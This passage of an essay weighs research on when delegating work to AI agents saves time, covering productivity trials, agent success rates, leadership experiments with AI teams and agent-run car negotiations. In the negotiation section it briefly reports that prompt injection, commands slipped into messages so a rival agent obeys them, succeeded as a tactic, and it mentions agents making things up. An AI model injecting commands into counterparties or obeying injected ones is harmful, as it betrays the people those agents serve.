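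*Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the weaker checking without saying that it was confined to this group. It adds that people who reviewed the AI employee's work were no more inclined to adopt AI, and that they reported more concern about being replaced and less trust in how their workplace would use it. Calling the AI an employee thus encouraged some managers to let go of responsibility, which they cannot really transfer, but did not make anyone more willing to hand over work. Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that since nobody can fire an AI or review its performance, a person has to be responsible for the process.

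### Is this perceived risk under another name?

Chopra's account already includes perceived risk, and much of what looks like reluctance to give up control is perceived risk. The founder who fears losing customers and the user who worries about the mail server are both guessing how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. A useful test is whether someone would still refuse if the agent were certain to succeed. That certainty would remove the fear of blame but leave the wish to do the work oneself.

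The wish to do a task oneself can be included in the formula for the expected saving as a separate term, c, subtracted for every delegated task whatever the result. For someone who hates the task, c is negative. With a perfect agent, delegating the restaurant booking saves only three minutes before subtracting c, so even a mild preference for doing it oneself is enough to prevent delegation. Delegating Mollick's seven-hour task saves five hours, which few people would give up for the satisfaction of building a financial model by hand, though a novelist might to write a chapter.

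The card game is good evidence that c exists, because its players faced no angry customers and still gave up money, by their own estimates. Fehr and colleagues also found that aversion to risk or loss explained little of how hard people searched. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues is also evidence of a separate drawback, lost fulfilment. Neither study shows how large c is for a typical office task, where an employer may insist on the quicker method and the worker may be glad to be rid of the job. The founders' answers don't show this either, because Colaiacovo and Koning measured beliefs about how often AI does well, not about how bad its failures would be.

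Software development's lead in adopting agents fits both the view that people worry about errors and the view that they are reluctant to give up control. A programmer can inspect an agent's changes before they reach customers and undo them afterwards. This limits the damage from errors, and it leaves the final decision with the programmer even when the agent writes all the code.

Two changes to the terms of delegation would help separate the explanations. The first is a promise by the seller to pay for an agent's mistakes, which should lead people who fear losses to delegate more but have little effect on people who dislike giving up decisions. The second, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, is a veto window, in which the agent acts unless the user objects within a set time. If people who could already check and undo an agent's work delegated much more once they had a veto, but almost never used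 it, that would suggest they had held back because they wanted control itself.

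## The view that better agents will remove most of the burden

Perhaps people seldom delegated to agents because the agents weren't good enough. In 2024 a user could brief an agent well, check its work carefully and still lose time because the agent failed too often. A better agent succeeds more often, which raises the expected saving. It can also reduce the overhead by filling gaps in the brief correctly and leaving fewer faults to repair. On this view, people will delegate more as models improve, whether or not anyone teaches them how.

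### From a slowdown to a probable speed-up

METR produced the best-known evidence that AI could waste its users' time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

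The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Becker and colleagues warned that much of the result was specific to this setting, and that later models might speed up the same developers. It is hard for AI to speed up developers who know a project this well, because they work quickly by hand and know many things about the code that nobody has written down.

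METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI cut the original developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%. Both estimates are imprecise, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase in time for the original developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

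The experiment depended on people doing about half their tasks without AI, and fewer were now willing to. Some developers declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

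As an invented example, suppose AI saves a developer 4% on seven tasks and 50% on three others, and all ten take equally long by hand. If the developer submits only the first seven, the experiment measures a saving of 4%, although the average across all ten is about 18%. METR (2026) treats its estimates as a likely lower bound because of this kind of selection. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

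METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The developers' refusal to work without AI is weak evidence too, because those in the first trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants spent eight hours making a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, randomly assigned. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the better model cut the human time by nearly half. This was a pilot with a single task, and its result is unusually easy to check because anyone can time the program. Measurement is becoming harder elsewhere. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues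 observe this about METR's tests of the models themselves in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

### High success on some tasks and low success on others

OpenAI's researchers delegate much of their work to agents, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. Between March and October, the rate at which agents succeeded without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring models for problems during training and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

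The table below applies the break-even formula to these rates, assuming that briefing and checking take one hour in total and that the researcher redoes every failure by hand. The task lengths are midpoints for the first four rows and guesses for the last two.

| Task | By hand | Unaided success | Average result of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours, March | 3 h | 23% | loses 19 min |
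| Two to four hours, October | 3 h | 46% | saves 23 min |
| Four to eight hours, March | 6 h | 13% | loses 13 min |
| Four to eight hours, October | 6 h | 35% | saves 66 min |
| Monitoring training runs | 3 h | 79% | saves 82 min |
| Writing serving code | 3 h | 25% | loses 15 min |

On these assumptions, delegating went from a small loss to a gain in seven months, with no change in how well anyone briefs or checks. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they learned to pick more suitable ones, that would explain part of the improvement.

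Users can't decide which tasks to delegate from the success rate alone. If an agent misses a problem in a training run, the researcher may not find out until much later. If the researcher spends 15 minutes on instructions and then doesn't check the work, delegating three hours of monitoring at a 79% success rate is worthwhile only if the loss from each missed problem is less than about 13 hours of work or its equivalent. The loss from a ruined training run could easily be greater. Faulty serving code may be much easier to catch. If automated tests cut the check to five minutes and the brief takes 15, delegating a three-hour coding task saves 25 minutes on average, even though the agent fails three times in four.

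Uneven success also makes first impressions unreliable, so two equally skilled people could reach opposite opinions of the same agent. If attempts are independent, a beginner who asks for serving code three times has a 42% chance of seeing all three attempts fail. For monitoring, the chance is about 1%.

With some help, agents finish many tasks they can't finish alone. The Rundown AI notes that in OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. If that still held in October, agents with help finished more than 70% of such tasks, twice the unaided rate. This inference is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the reports and left uncertain outcomes out of the earlier one. But it suggests that the table overstates failures and that supervision is still a large part of the work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*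 (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development".

The researchers still value the agents. The median researcher said they would rather lose 40% of the team's headcount than lose the agents. But at list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, and few people outside an AI company could spend that much to save a few hours' work.

### Perplexity's comparison of an assistant and an agent

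Perplexity sells both a conversational assistant and an agent, so it can compare them on the same requests. The assistant, Perplexity Search, answers questions with citations. The agent, Perplexity Computer, came out in February 2026 and can also run code, create files and use other online services. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) covers the three months from 27 February. Its contact authors are Jeremy Yang of Harvard Business School and Jerry Ma of Perplexity.

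People tend to send harder requests to an agent, which would distort a simple comparison. The researchers therefore looked for users who had opened a session in each product with almost the same words. They drew 10,000 such pairs from 8,357 users and kept only those in which Computer had gone beyond research, for example by creating a file.

Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. Its users also wrote more. They sent an average of 5.3 messages per session, compared with 2.8 for Search, and the median session contained 46% more user-written text. In 38% of sessions, Computer paused for the user, mostly to get approval or ask a question.

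Users seemed happier with the agent, showing clear dissatisfaction after 1.3% of its responses, compared with 2.9% for Search. But the researchers inferred dissatisfaction from what users did next, so someone who overlooked an error would count as satisfied. The paper also describes users as moving from doing the work to supervising it, but their messages changed very little. Requests to verify or revise something made up 24.6% of follow-ups with the agent and 23.6% with Search.

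The study's main result is that Computer cut the average time for a task from 269 minutes to 36, a saving of 87%. The 269 minutes is an estimate, since nobody timed people doing these tasks. The researchers listed the actions Computer took in each session and added up how long a skilled person would need for them, allowing five minutes for a typed command, ten for editing a file, 15 for writing a new one and half a minute for a click. They counted research as zero because Search does that too. The 36 minutes consist of the agent's 26 minutes of running time and an assumed ten minutes for the user to write the request and review the result.

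The 269 minutes may well be too high, because a person wouldn't take the same steps as the agent. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents overwhelmingly work by writing programs, so an agent might write a script where a person would drag a few cells in a spreadsheet. The method also counts a command twice if it fails and the agent runs it again. But the method leaves out the time a person would spend planning and reading Search's answers. As a cross-check, the researchers had a language model estimate the manual time from the request alone, which gave 227 minutes. They also interviewed 25 active users, whose comparisons implied a median speed-up of about 25 times, though enthusiasts may remember their successes best.

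The ten minutes matter more for judging how much time delegating takes. They cover 5.3 messages and all the checking, which leaves less than two minutes per message. Experts in GDPval took 109 minutes to review a piece of AI work. If checking took that long here, the total would be 135 minutes and the saving would fall from 87% to 50%. That probably understates the saving, because GDPval's tasks were longer.

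The researchers calculated that oversight could take 24 times as long as they assumed, or four hours, before the time saving disappeared. For shopping tasks, where the margin was smallest, it could take 11 times as long. The saving would also disappear if the estimates of manual time were seven times too high. These margins are wide, but each calculation changes only one assumption. If the manual times are three times too high and oversight takes an hour, the task takes 90 minutes by hand and 86 with the agent. The user could do something else during the agent's 26 minutes, but the agent would have to succeed more than two times in three to save any of the user's own time. The study's estimate doesn't include the time spent redoing failed work.

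The choice of pairs may also favour Computer, since people may have repeated a request there because Search's answer wasn't enough. Yang, in a summary of *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, adds that early users tend to be "AI-native", so later and more typical users may get different results. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* reports similar savings, with agents 88% to 97% faster than people and 90% to 96% cheaper, but it also found that the agents' work was worse, partly because they made things up. Perplexity's finding that Computer saves time is believable, and the saving on long tasks is likely to be large, but the 87% figure depends too much on assumed minutes to use as a forecast.

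### A higher fixed cost and a lower cost per step

The same paper has a simple model of when an agent is worth using. It divides a task into steps, such as looking up a fact or doing a calculation. Each tool has a fixed cost for every task and a further cost for every step:

*total cost = fixed cost + (cost per step × number of steps)*

Using an agent takes more fixed effort than using an assistant, because the user has to write a brief and review the work. But each step takes the user little effort, whereas with an assistant, the user has to carry out each step.

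Suppose a task of *n* steps takes 2 + 10*n* minutes with an assistant and 20 + *n* minutes with an agent. The two are equal when

*2 + 10n = 20 + n, so 9n = 18 and n = 2*

A one-step task takes 12 minutes with the assistant and 21 with the agent. A two-step task takes 22 minutes with either, and a ten-step task takes 102 minutes with the assistant and 30 with the agent.

For short tasks, reducing the fixed time spent explaining and checking helps more than reducing the time per step. If the agent's time per step fell from one minute to nothing, the break-even point would fall only from 2 steps to 1.8, and the assistant would still be quicker for a one-step task. If the fixed time fell from 20 minutes to 10, the agent would be quicker for tasks of any length. Someone who wants to return a parcel therefore gains little from a model that works faster or for longer without help, and needs one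 that requires less explanation and checking.

The model also uses a fixed review time, but longer work usually takes longer to review. If the user needs three minutes to check each step, the total time with the agent becomes 20 + 4*n* minutes and the break-even point rises to three steps. At nine minutes per step, using the agent never saves time.

Perplexity's data only partly support the model. The longer messages to Computer are consistent with a higher fixed cost, though message length doesn't measure the time spent checking. The researchers also report a much lower cost per step with Computer, but that result follows largely from the number of minutes they assigned to each manual action.

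In the paper's own example, adding an agent leaves the user just as busy. The user has 87 units of effort and four possible tasks, of one, two, three and ten steps. A task takes 1 unit plus 17 per step with the assistant, or 18 units plus 1 per step with the agent. With only the assistant, the best choice is the two-step and three-step tasks, which take 35 and 52 units, or all 87. With both tools, the user can do all four tasks for 18, 20, 21 and 28 units, again 87 in total. The value of the finished work rises from 120 to 340. But the user now delegates three tasks, and briefing and reviewing take a fixed 18 units for each, or 54 of the 87. Better agents can thus reduce the burden of each task while making delegation a larger part of the day.

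### What people attempt when models improve

Use of agents has grown quickly as the products have improved. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside its original audience of software developers. The share of individual users who had asked for at least one task that would take a person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Most of these people can hardly have become managers in six months, so the growth is evidence against a strong version of the view that lack of management experience is the obstacle. But Codex also gained features and publicity over the same period, so better models may not explain all of the growth.

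In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes a study with Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago that used Cursor's data to follow developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT‑5.2, came out during that time. The average number of messages per user rose by 44%. Messages about simple work rose by 22% and those about complex work by 68%.

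At first, developers used the better models to do more of the same kind of work. They moved on to more complex tasks after four to six weeks. Melas-Kyriazi suggests that they needed time to discover what the models could do, and that their companies needed time to reorganize. Each new model therefore requires users to repeat some of the "discovery" that Chopra describes, because their knowledge of what to delegate goes out of date.

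The growth also varied by type of work. Messages about documentation rose by 62% and those about code review by 51%, but those about the look of an interface rose by only 15%. Melas-Kyriazi attributes this to developers having more generated code to understand and manage. The study had no comparison group without the new models, and more messages could mean either more delegated tasks or more corrections to each one. Still, the rise in code review is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models simply remove the burden of checking.

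People with access to the same models use them very differently. According to Cursor, the most active 10% of its users accounted for nearly two-thirds of the text its models processed over four weeks. In the most active group, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the top tenth. Some of the gap must reflect how much programming people do, but running several agents at once is also a habit users have to learn.

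Agents also lead people to take on unfamiliar work. Perplexity's researchers estimated each user's occupation from the topics of their searches, and found that 59% of requests to Computer fell outside it, compared with 50% for Search. Some of the people they interviewed had built software without a technical background or prepared legal work without legal training. The researchers expect agents to be most useful for work that is expensive to produce but relatively easy to verify. A web page may fit that description, but a legal document doesn't if the user has no legal training. As agents get better at work outside their users' expertise, more people will delegate tasks they can't check.

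### Agents behind simple interfaces

Writing on Inverted Passion, Chopra expects agents to spread without most people learning to delegate. He predicts that agents will disappear "behind interfaces that people actually find cognitively simple to use", where people only have to tap, swipe and click. Such a product gives people options to react to, so they don't have to write a brief.

This would reduce the fixed time spent on briefing and checking, which has to be small for delegating a short task to save time. The restaurant booking took ten minutes by hand, compared with four minutes to brief the agent and three to check its work. Suppose an app already stores the user's allergies, budget and neighbourhood, and offers three free tables for Friday. Choosing one and reading the confirmation might take two minutes. The break-even success rate would drop from 70% to 20%, and a perfect agent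 would save eight minutes instead of three.

Someone must still decide what the user wants. In a restaurant booking app, the designer does much of this in advance by choosing which questions to ask and which options to show. One design can serve millions of bookings because most diners care about the same few things. It works less well for people with unusual requests, who may accept a poor option because it is the easiest to tap. An agent that asks its own questions could adapt better than a fixed menu, but the user would still have to know the answers.

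Even expert users keep much of this work for themselves. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the model to propose research directions, but when developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of its responses, more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

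Similarly, an agent can suggest guests and restaurants for a client dinner, but the suggestions will be useful only once the host has decided what the dinner is for.

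## Does experience of managing people carry over to agents?

Even with better agents, someone has to decide what the work is for and judge the result, as managers do with their staff. If managers turn out to be better at this with agents too, managing might have taught them how, or people with the right abilities might be more likely to become managers. The best experiment on the question found that the same people are good at leading humans and AI, but it doesn't show how they became good at it.

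### The same leaders with human and AI teams

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested how well 249 people led teams of three human followers and teams of three agents built on GPT-4o. The leader and followers worked together to solve a puzzle, such as identifying a rare fish and the virus infecting it. Each member had eight clues, four shared with the whole team and four known only to that member. Some clues ruled out an answer and others were irrelevant.

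Followers could write only to the leader, so the leader had to question them, combine their clues and decide on an answer before time ran out. Because the clues sometimes left several answers equally likely, leaders divided 100 points among five options. In one example, the correct response was to give two of the options 50 points each. Leaders who scored one standard deviation above average typically gave those two options 83 points in total. Those one standard deviation below average gave them 46, only slightly more than the 40 that guessing would produce.

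Each leader worked with six human teams and six AI teams, and about half the leaders started with the AI teams. The researchers assigned human followers at random, so if a leader's teams consistently did better than their members' skills predicted, the leader was probably the reason. Teams with good leaders solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for teams with poor leaders, averaged over both kinds of team. Replacing an average leader with a good one raised a team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations. The effect was still about 0.55 after adjusting for leaders' skill at solving such puzzles alone, their typing speed and their scores on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

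Leaders' scores with people and with AI correlated at 0.81, where 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly. That figure includes a correction for luck. A score based on six puzzles is partly luck, which makes two tests look less alike than the abilities they measure, so researchers adjust for how consistent each test is:

*corrected correlation = raw correlation ÷ √(consistency of first test × consistency of second test)*

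The raw correlation was 0.67, which implies that the correction divided it by about 0.83. Controlling for skill at the puzzles themselves lowered the corrected correlation to 0.69 and the raw one to 0.52. The corrected figures better show whether leading people and leading AI draw on the same ability. But a company choosing agent users by their results with six human teams would have only the raw scores, which account for about 45% of the variation in people's AI scores.

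Good leaders also behaved much the same way with both kinds of team. They asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their followers and more often wrote "we" and "us". Writing more words made no difference. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion got better results in human teams, but with AI the association was about half as strong and fell just short of statistical significance. Some leaders said strong human followers were better to work with because they filtered information and occasionally suggested a better way to tackle the puzzles.

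The results are good evidence that some of the skill is general, but the puzzles differ from delegating work to an agent. The followers had facts that the leader needed, so asking questions was bound to help. A user who delegates to an agent usually has the missing facts, such as a client's allergy or a phrase the boss dislikes. The leaders also worked out the final answer themselves, and never had to hand over a whole task, decide how much authority to give away, or check a finished document for mistakes. Some clues were irrelevant, but the researchers didn't plant false ones, whereas an agent's report may contain something it made up.

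The experiment also provides little evidence about experience. Weidmann and colleagues didn't compare leaders' scores with whether the leaders had ever managed anyone. Age is the closest substitute, since older people have had more chances to manage, and good leaders were no older than poor ones. The strongest predictors were skills, including fluid intelligence, recognizing emotions in faces, and assigning workers to tasks in a game. A person might have these skills without ever having held a job that uses them.

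Willingness to lead a team of AI agents didn't indicate a talent for it. People who were more willing tended to overrate their own performance (a correlation of 0.29), and the correlation was almost the same for human teams. Many early enthusiasts for agents may therefore be worse at directing them than they think.

### Experienced programmers and agents' code

Programmers delegate real work to agents, and some have decades of experience in their jobs. Sarkar's 2025 study of the code editor Cursor used data from 86,665 developers at 1,000 organizations. Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. After that change, weekly merges (finished changes added to a team's shared code) rose by 39% at 24 organizations with access to Cursor, relative to eight without it. These figures come from a summary in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering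 Leadership, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Teams were not significantly more likely to undo their changes over the next six months. The gain is large, but the comparison group is small, and an average doesn't show which developers benefited.

More experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often. Each additional 6.6 years of work experience (one standard deviation) went with a 6% higher acceptance rate. If a typical developer accepted half of the agent's code, someone with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53%. With autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, it was less experienced developers who accepted more.

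In earlier trials of an AI coding assistant, less experienced developers were also more likely to adopt the assistant and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined these three randomized trials, which covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. Access to the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%.

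One explanation for the reversal is that autocomplete helps with work the programmer has already begun. It can supply a command that a beginner doesn't know but an expert could have typed anyway. An agent needs someone to decide what to build and describe it. Experienced developers seem to do more of this in advance. For each additional 6.6 years of experience, they were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send the agent a planning message before any code was written, and 0.8 points less likely to ask it to explain code. Developers who planned first also accepted more of the results. These differences are small, and LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that nearly two-thirds of first messages simply asked the agent to write code.

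But people can accept code that is incorrect. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers, more than twice the difference associated with 6.6 years of experience. Designers are unlikely to be better than engineers at specifying or judging code, so they probably made simpler requests or checked the code less carefully. Experienced developers might also make simpler requests. Carelessness alone probably doesn't explain their higher acceptance rate, because they didn't accept more autocomplete suggestions too.

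Years of work don't measure management experience, either. Senior people are more likely to manage, so if the advantage came from managing people, it should have shrunk a good deal when Sarkar compared developers of similar seniority. It was still there after Sarkar controlled for seniority, role and sector. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership attributes it to knowledge of the organization and better judgement of the code. A programmer can gain both from ten years of writing software and reviewing colleagues' work, without supervising anyone. But senior programmers often guide junior ones informally, so the controls can't rule out some benefit from practice at delegating.

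### When the only difference is who wrote the brief

People could correct the AI as it worked in both the puzzles and the programming, but not in the bargaining experiment that Imas, Lee and Misra describe in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Each participant wrote two sets of instructions for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry, one for a buyer and one for a seller. Without a deal, the seller would get $18,000 by trading the car in and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal gave the two sides $4,000 to divide. Participants could run as many simulated negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions, and they earned a larger bonus if their agents won more of the money.

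Everyone had the same goal and the same information about the car, but the results varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people negotiated directly. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated shoppers, puts the variance 16.5% higher with agents and attributes about 73% of the variation in how the agents split the money to who wrote the instructions.

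Part of the reason is that people follow social norms that the agents mostly ignored. According to eLLMo, about 35% of deals between people split the $4,000 equally, compared with about 14% of deals between agents. Imas said in Empiricrafting's podcast interview *Alex Imas* that splitting the difference keeps human results close together, and that agents didn't do it unless instructed to. A human negotiator would know the custom without being told.

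People who negotiate well themselves may not write good instructions for agents. In eLLMo, women did worse than men when they sold a car themselves, but agents instructed by women did better as sellers than agents instructed by men. The agents had no information about who had written their instructions. The experiment doesn't directly test whether the same person does well at both tasks, because 299 people instructed agents and a separate group of 304 negotiated for themselves. A direct test would have the same people do both, as in the leadership experiment.

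Imas and colleagues report that individual characteristics, including personality, demographics and attitudes to risk, accounted for about 17% of the variation, while a numerical summary of the wording of the instructions accounted for 63%. The characteristics listed in eLLMo also include cognitive reflection (the habit of questioning a first intuition) and experience of negotiating. The last of these is the closest this study comes to measuring whether experience with people carries over to agents.

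### Machine fluency and specification hazard

Imas and colleagues use the term *machine fluency* for the ability to get an agent to pursue your goal. They found that it varied considerably between people and depended partly on their individual characteristics. If it is a lasting skill, someone who has it would do better with an agent than an equally well-informed person who doesn't.

The bargaining results alone don't establish that some people have a lasting skill at instructing agents. Each person submitted one set of instructions per role, and the agents used those instructions in every negotiation, so a lucky phrase would have helped repeatedly and looked like skill. To rule out luck, researchers would have to test whether the people who wrote good instructions for selling a car also wrote good ones for renting a flat or planning a trip. Bargaining over a fixed sum also exaggerates the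 importance of small differences, since every extra dollar for one side comes from the other. If everyone became better at instructing agents, the average share would still be half. Office tasks aren't contests like this, and two adequate briefs may produce equally useful reports.

*Specification hazard* is the risk that an agent works towards something other than what its user meant, because the instructions are incomplete. Employers face a similar problem, which economists call moral hazard, when workers know what the employer wants but put in less effort than they should. Employers respond with bonuses and the threat of dismissal, but such incentives wouldn't correct an agent that may already be trying hard at the wrong thing. In eLLMo's example, a seller's agent told to "get the best deal possible" might take this to mean it should avoid conflict. An instruction to refuse anything below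 $20,000 might fix that.

Motivating staff is a large part of a manager's job, but if Imas and colleagues are right, it is of little use with agents. Stating the purpose and limits of a task should carry over better. The leadership experiment is consistent with this, since asking questions helped with both human and AI teams, and positive emotion mattered less with AI.

In a larger competition, knowledge of how people negotiate was useful but not enough. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions came from competitors. Warm agents did better on every main measure of success. Walsh, in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, explains that aggressive agents sometimes won good terms but more often ended up with no deal, much as a human bully might. But tactics specific to AI, which experience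 of human negotiation would hardly suggest, also worked well. One was to have the agent reason step by step before replying. Another was prompt injection, which means slipping commands into a message so that the other side's agent obeys them.

The competition's result on warmth need not contradict the leadership result, because the competition's agents were warm towards one another, whereas Weidmann and colleagues measured how warmly a person wrote to their own AI followers. A user can tell an agent to be charming to a supplier without writing warmly to the agent.

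The quality of the model can matter as well as the instructions. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference to the haggling in their car experiment. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, however, the model did make a difference. Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Anthropic used their answers to instruct a trading agent for each of them. Practical Ecommerce reports that agents running on Opus, the stronger model, earned $2.68 more per sale and paid $2.45 less per purchase than those running on the smaller Haiku. The results probably differ because strong agents could meet weak ones in Project Deal, while every agent in the car experiment used the same model, according to eLLMo, so an upgrade would have strengthened both sides equally. The interviews may also have made people's own skill at writing instructions less important.

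Andrey Fradkin, who co-hosted Imas's podcast interview, objected that personal agents will soon call on specialist bargaining agents, making the user's exact wording matter less. Imas agreed that designers could avoid the effect this way. He described the experiment as an "existence proof", meaning that it shows the effect can occur but not how large it will be in practice. Fradkin's objection also applies to any other job common enough for someone to build a good specialist agent. It applies less to work that only one office does, because the office's own staff must write the instructions.

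### Learning by using AI

Practice with AI may also build skill, and far more people can get it than can manage staff. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), an edition of Anthropic's Economic Index published in March, used conversations from one week in February to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone who had joined since. The longer-term users were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation.

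Anthropic also compared users within narrowly defined tasks, such as valuing a particular company, to check whether longer-standing users were more successful because they asked for easier things. The difference fell to about three points, or about four when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country. Longer-standing users also brought work that required more education, which makes it less likely that easy requests explain their success.

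These controls can't account for users who left. Suppose that nobody improves with experience, and that half of all new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 80%, an average of 70%. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second give up within six months, the more successful users who remain outnumber the others two to one, and the average rises to about 73%. Departures alone have then produced a three-point gap, as large as the one Anthropic found within tasks. These figures are invented and don't show that this happened, but Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot observe former users, and that early adopters may always have been different, for example because more of them were programmers.

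Success is also hard to measure from a conversation. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded without seeing whether a spreadsheet later proved wrong or a client accepted the report. Experienced users may state what they want more clearly, and an answer that meets a clear request is easier to mark as a success. Clearer requests would be an improvement in briefing, but they might not make the work more accurate.

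Longer-standing users were much less likely to give Claude an instruction and leave it to do the whole job, and more likely to refine the work over several turns. Experienced users of Claude Code, by contrast, let the agent run with fewer approvals. The same people may do both. Anthropic notes that coding work has been moving from its chat service to more automated tools, so experienced users may give agents the jobs they want to hand over and use chat for those they want to think through. If so, success in chat is only indirect evidence of skill with agents.

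Heavy users of agents have habits that look like management. On Cursor, 81% of the heaviest users ran subagents, to which a main agent assigns parts of a job, compared with 15% of users around the median. But Cursor grouped users by how much text its models processed for them, and running subagents increases that amount. The comparison therefore can't show whether practice led people to use subagents or using subagents made them heavy users.

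### An experiment that could separate the explanations

People may do well with agents because of management skill, subject expertise, general ability or practice with agents. These tend to occur together, and the executives in Mollick's class could have drawn on all four. An employer dealing with slow adoption needs to know which matters most. It could teach delegation if management skill matters most, give agents to specialists first if expertise does, or allow people time to practise if practice does. If general ability explained nearly everything, none of these would help much.

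So far, there is better evidence that subject knowledge and general ability help people work with agents than that years of managing do. Fluid intelligence predicted success with AI teams. The developers' advantage remained when Sarkar compared people of similar seniority, which suggests that knowing the code and the organization matters. Practice probably helps too, but the apparent improvement in those studies may arise partly because less successful users left. Good leaders still raised their teams' scores after adjustment for intelligence and puzzle-solving, which suggests that leading may be a distinct skill. But a short test measures intelligence imperfectly, so the adjustment may not have removed all of its effect.

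A suitable experiment might recruit 240 nurses and accountants who have used agents little. Half would have supervised staff for at least five years and half never would have, but both halves would have spent similar lengths of time in their profession. Everyone would take a reasoning test at the start. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to four equal groups. One group would take a ten-hour course in delegating to human assistants, with no AI in it, one would practise with an agent for ten hours, one would do both, and one would do neither. Unrelated training would fill the hours of any part a group missed, so everyone would train for 20 hours.

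Afterwards each person would delegate six tasks to the same agent, three from nursing administration and three from accounting. Experts who didn't know who had written the briefs would decide whether the work was usable. The researchers would also record all the time people spent on briefing, supervision and checking, because otherwise someone could score well just by spending longer on a task than it would take to do by hand.

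The researchers could test briefing and checking separately. To test briefing, they could have an agent carry out each person's brief several times without further human help, then average the results to reduce the effect of luck. To test checking, they could give everyone the same draft containing known errors and count how many each person found. An accountant might write a mediocre brief but spot a wrong tax rate at once, while a ward manager might write a good brief but miss the error.

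| What matters most | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Management skill | The course on human assistants improves results with agents in both fields, and supervisors start ahead of similar colleagues |
| Subject expertise | People do much better in their own field, whether or not they have supervised anyone |
| General ability | The reasoning test predicts results in both fields, and supervisors do no better than others with the same score |
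| Practice with agents | Ten hours of practice improves results for supervisors and others alike |

If each person did six tasks, comparing the 120 people who took the course with the 120 who didn't would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in usable work from 60% to 70%. This assumes a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results on different tasks. Testing whether the course helps nurses more than accountants would require a much larger group.

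Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the studies of experienced users, because researchers can keep track of people who dislike agents or drop out. A study with random assignment would also test management training itself. Weidmann and colleagues point out that most leaders receive no formal training and that researchers seldom rigorously evaluate the training that exists. Their AI leadership test could make such evaluation cheaper, since it cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the version with human followers. The test would have to include delegating and checking work before it could measure success with agents.

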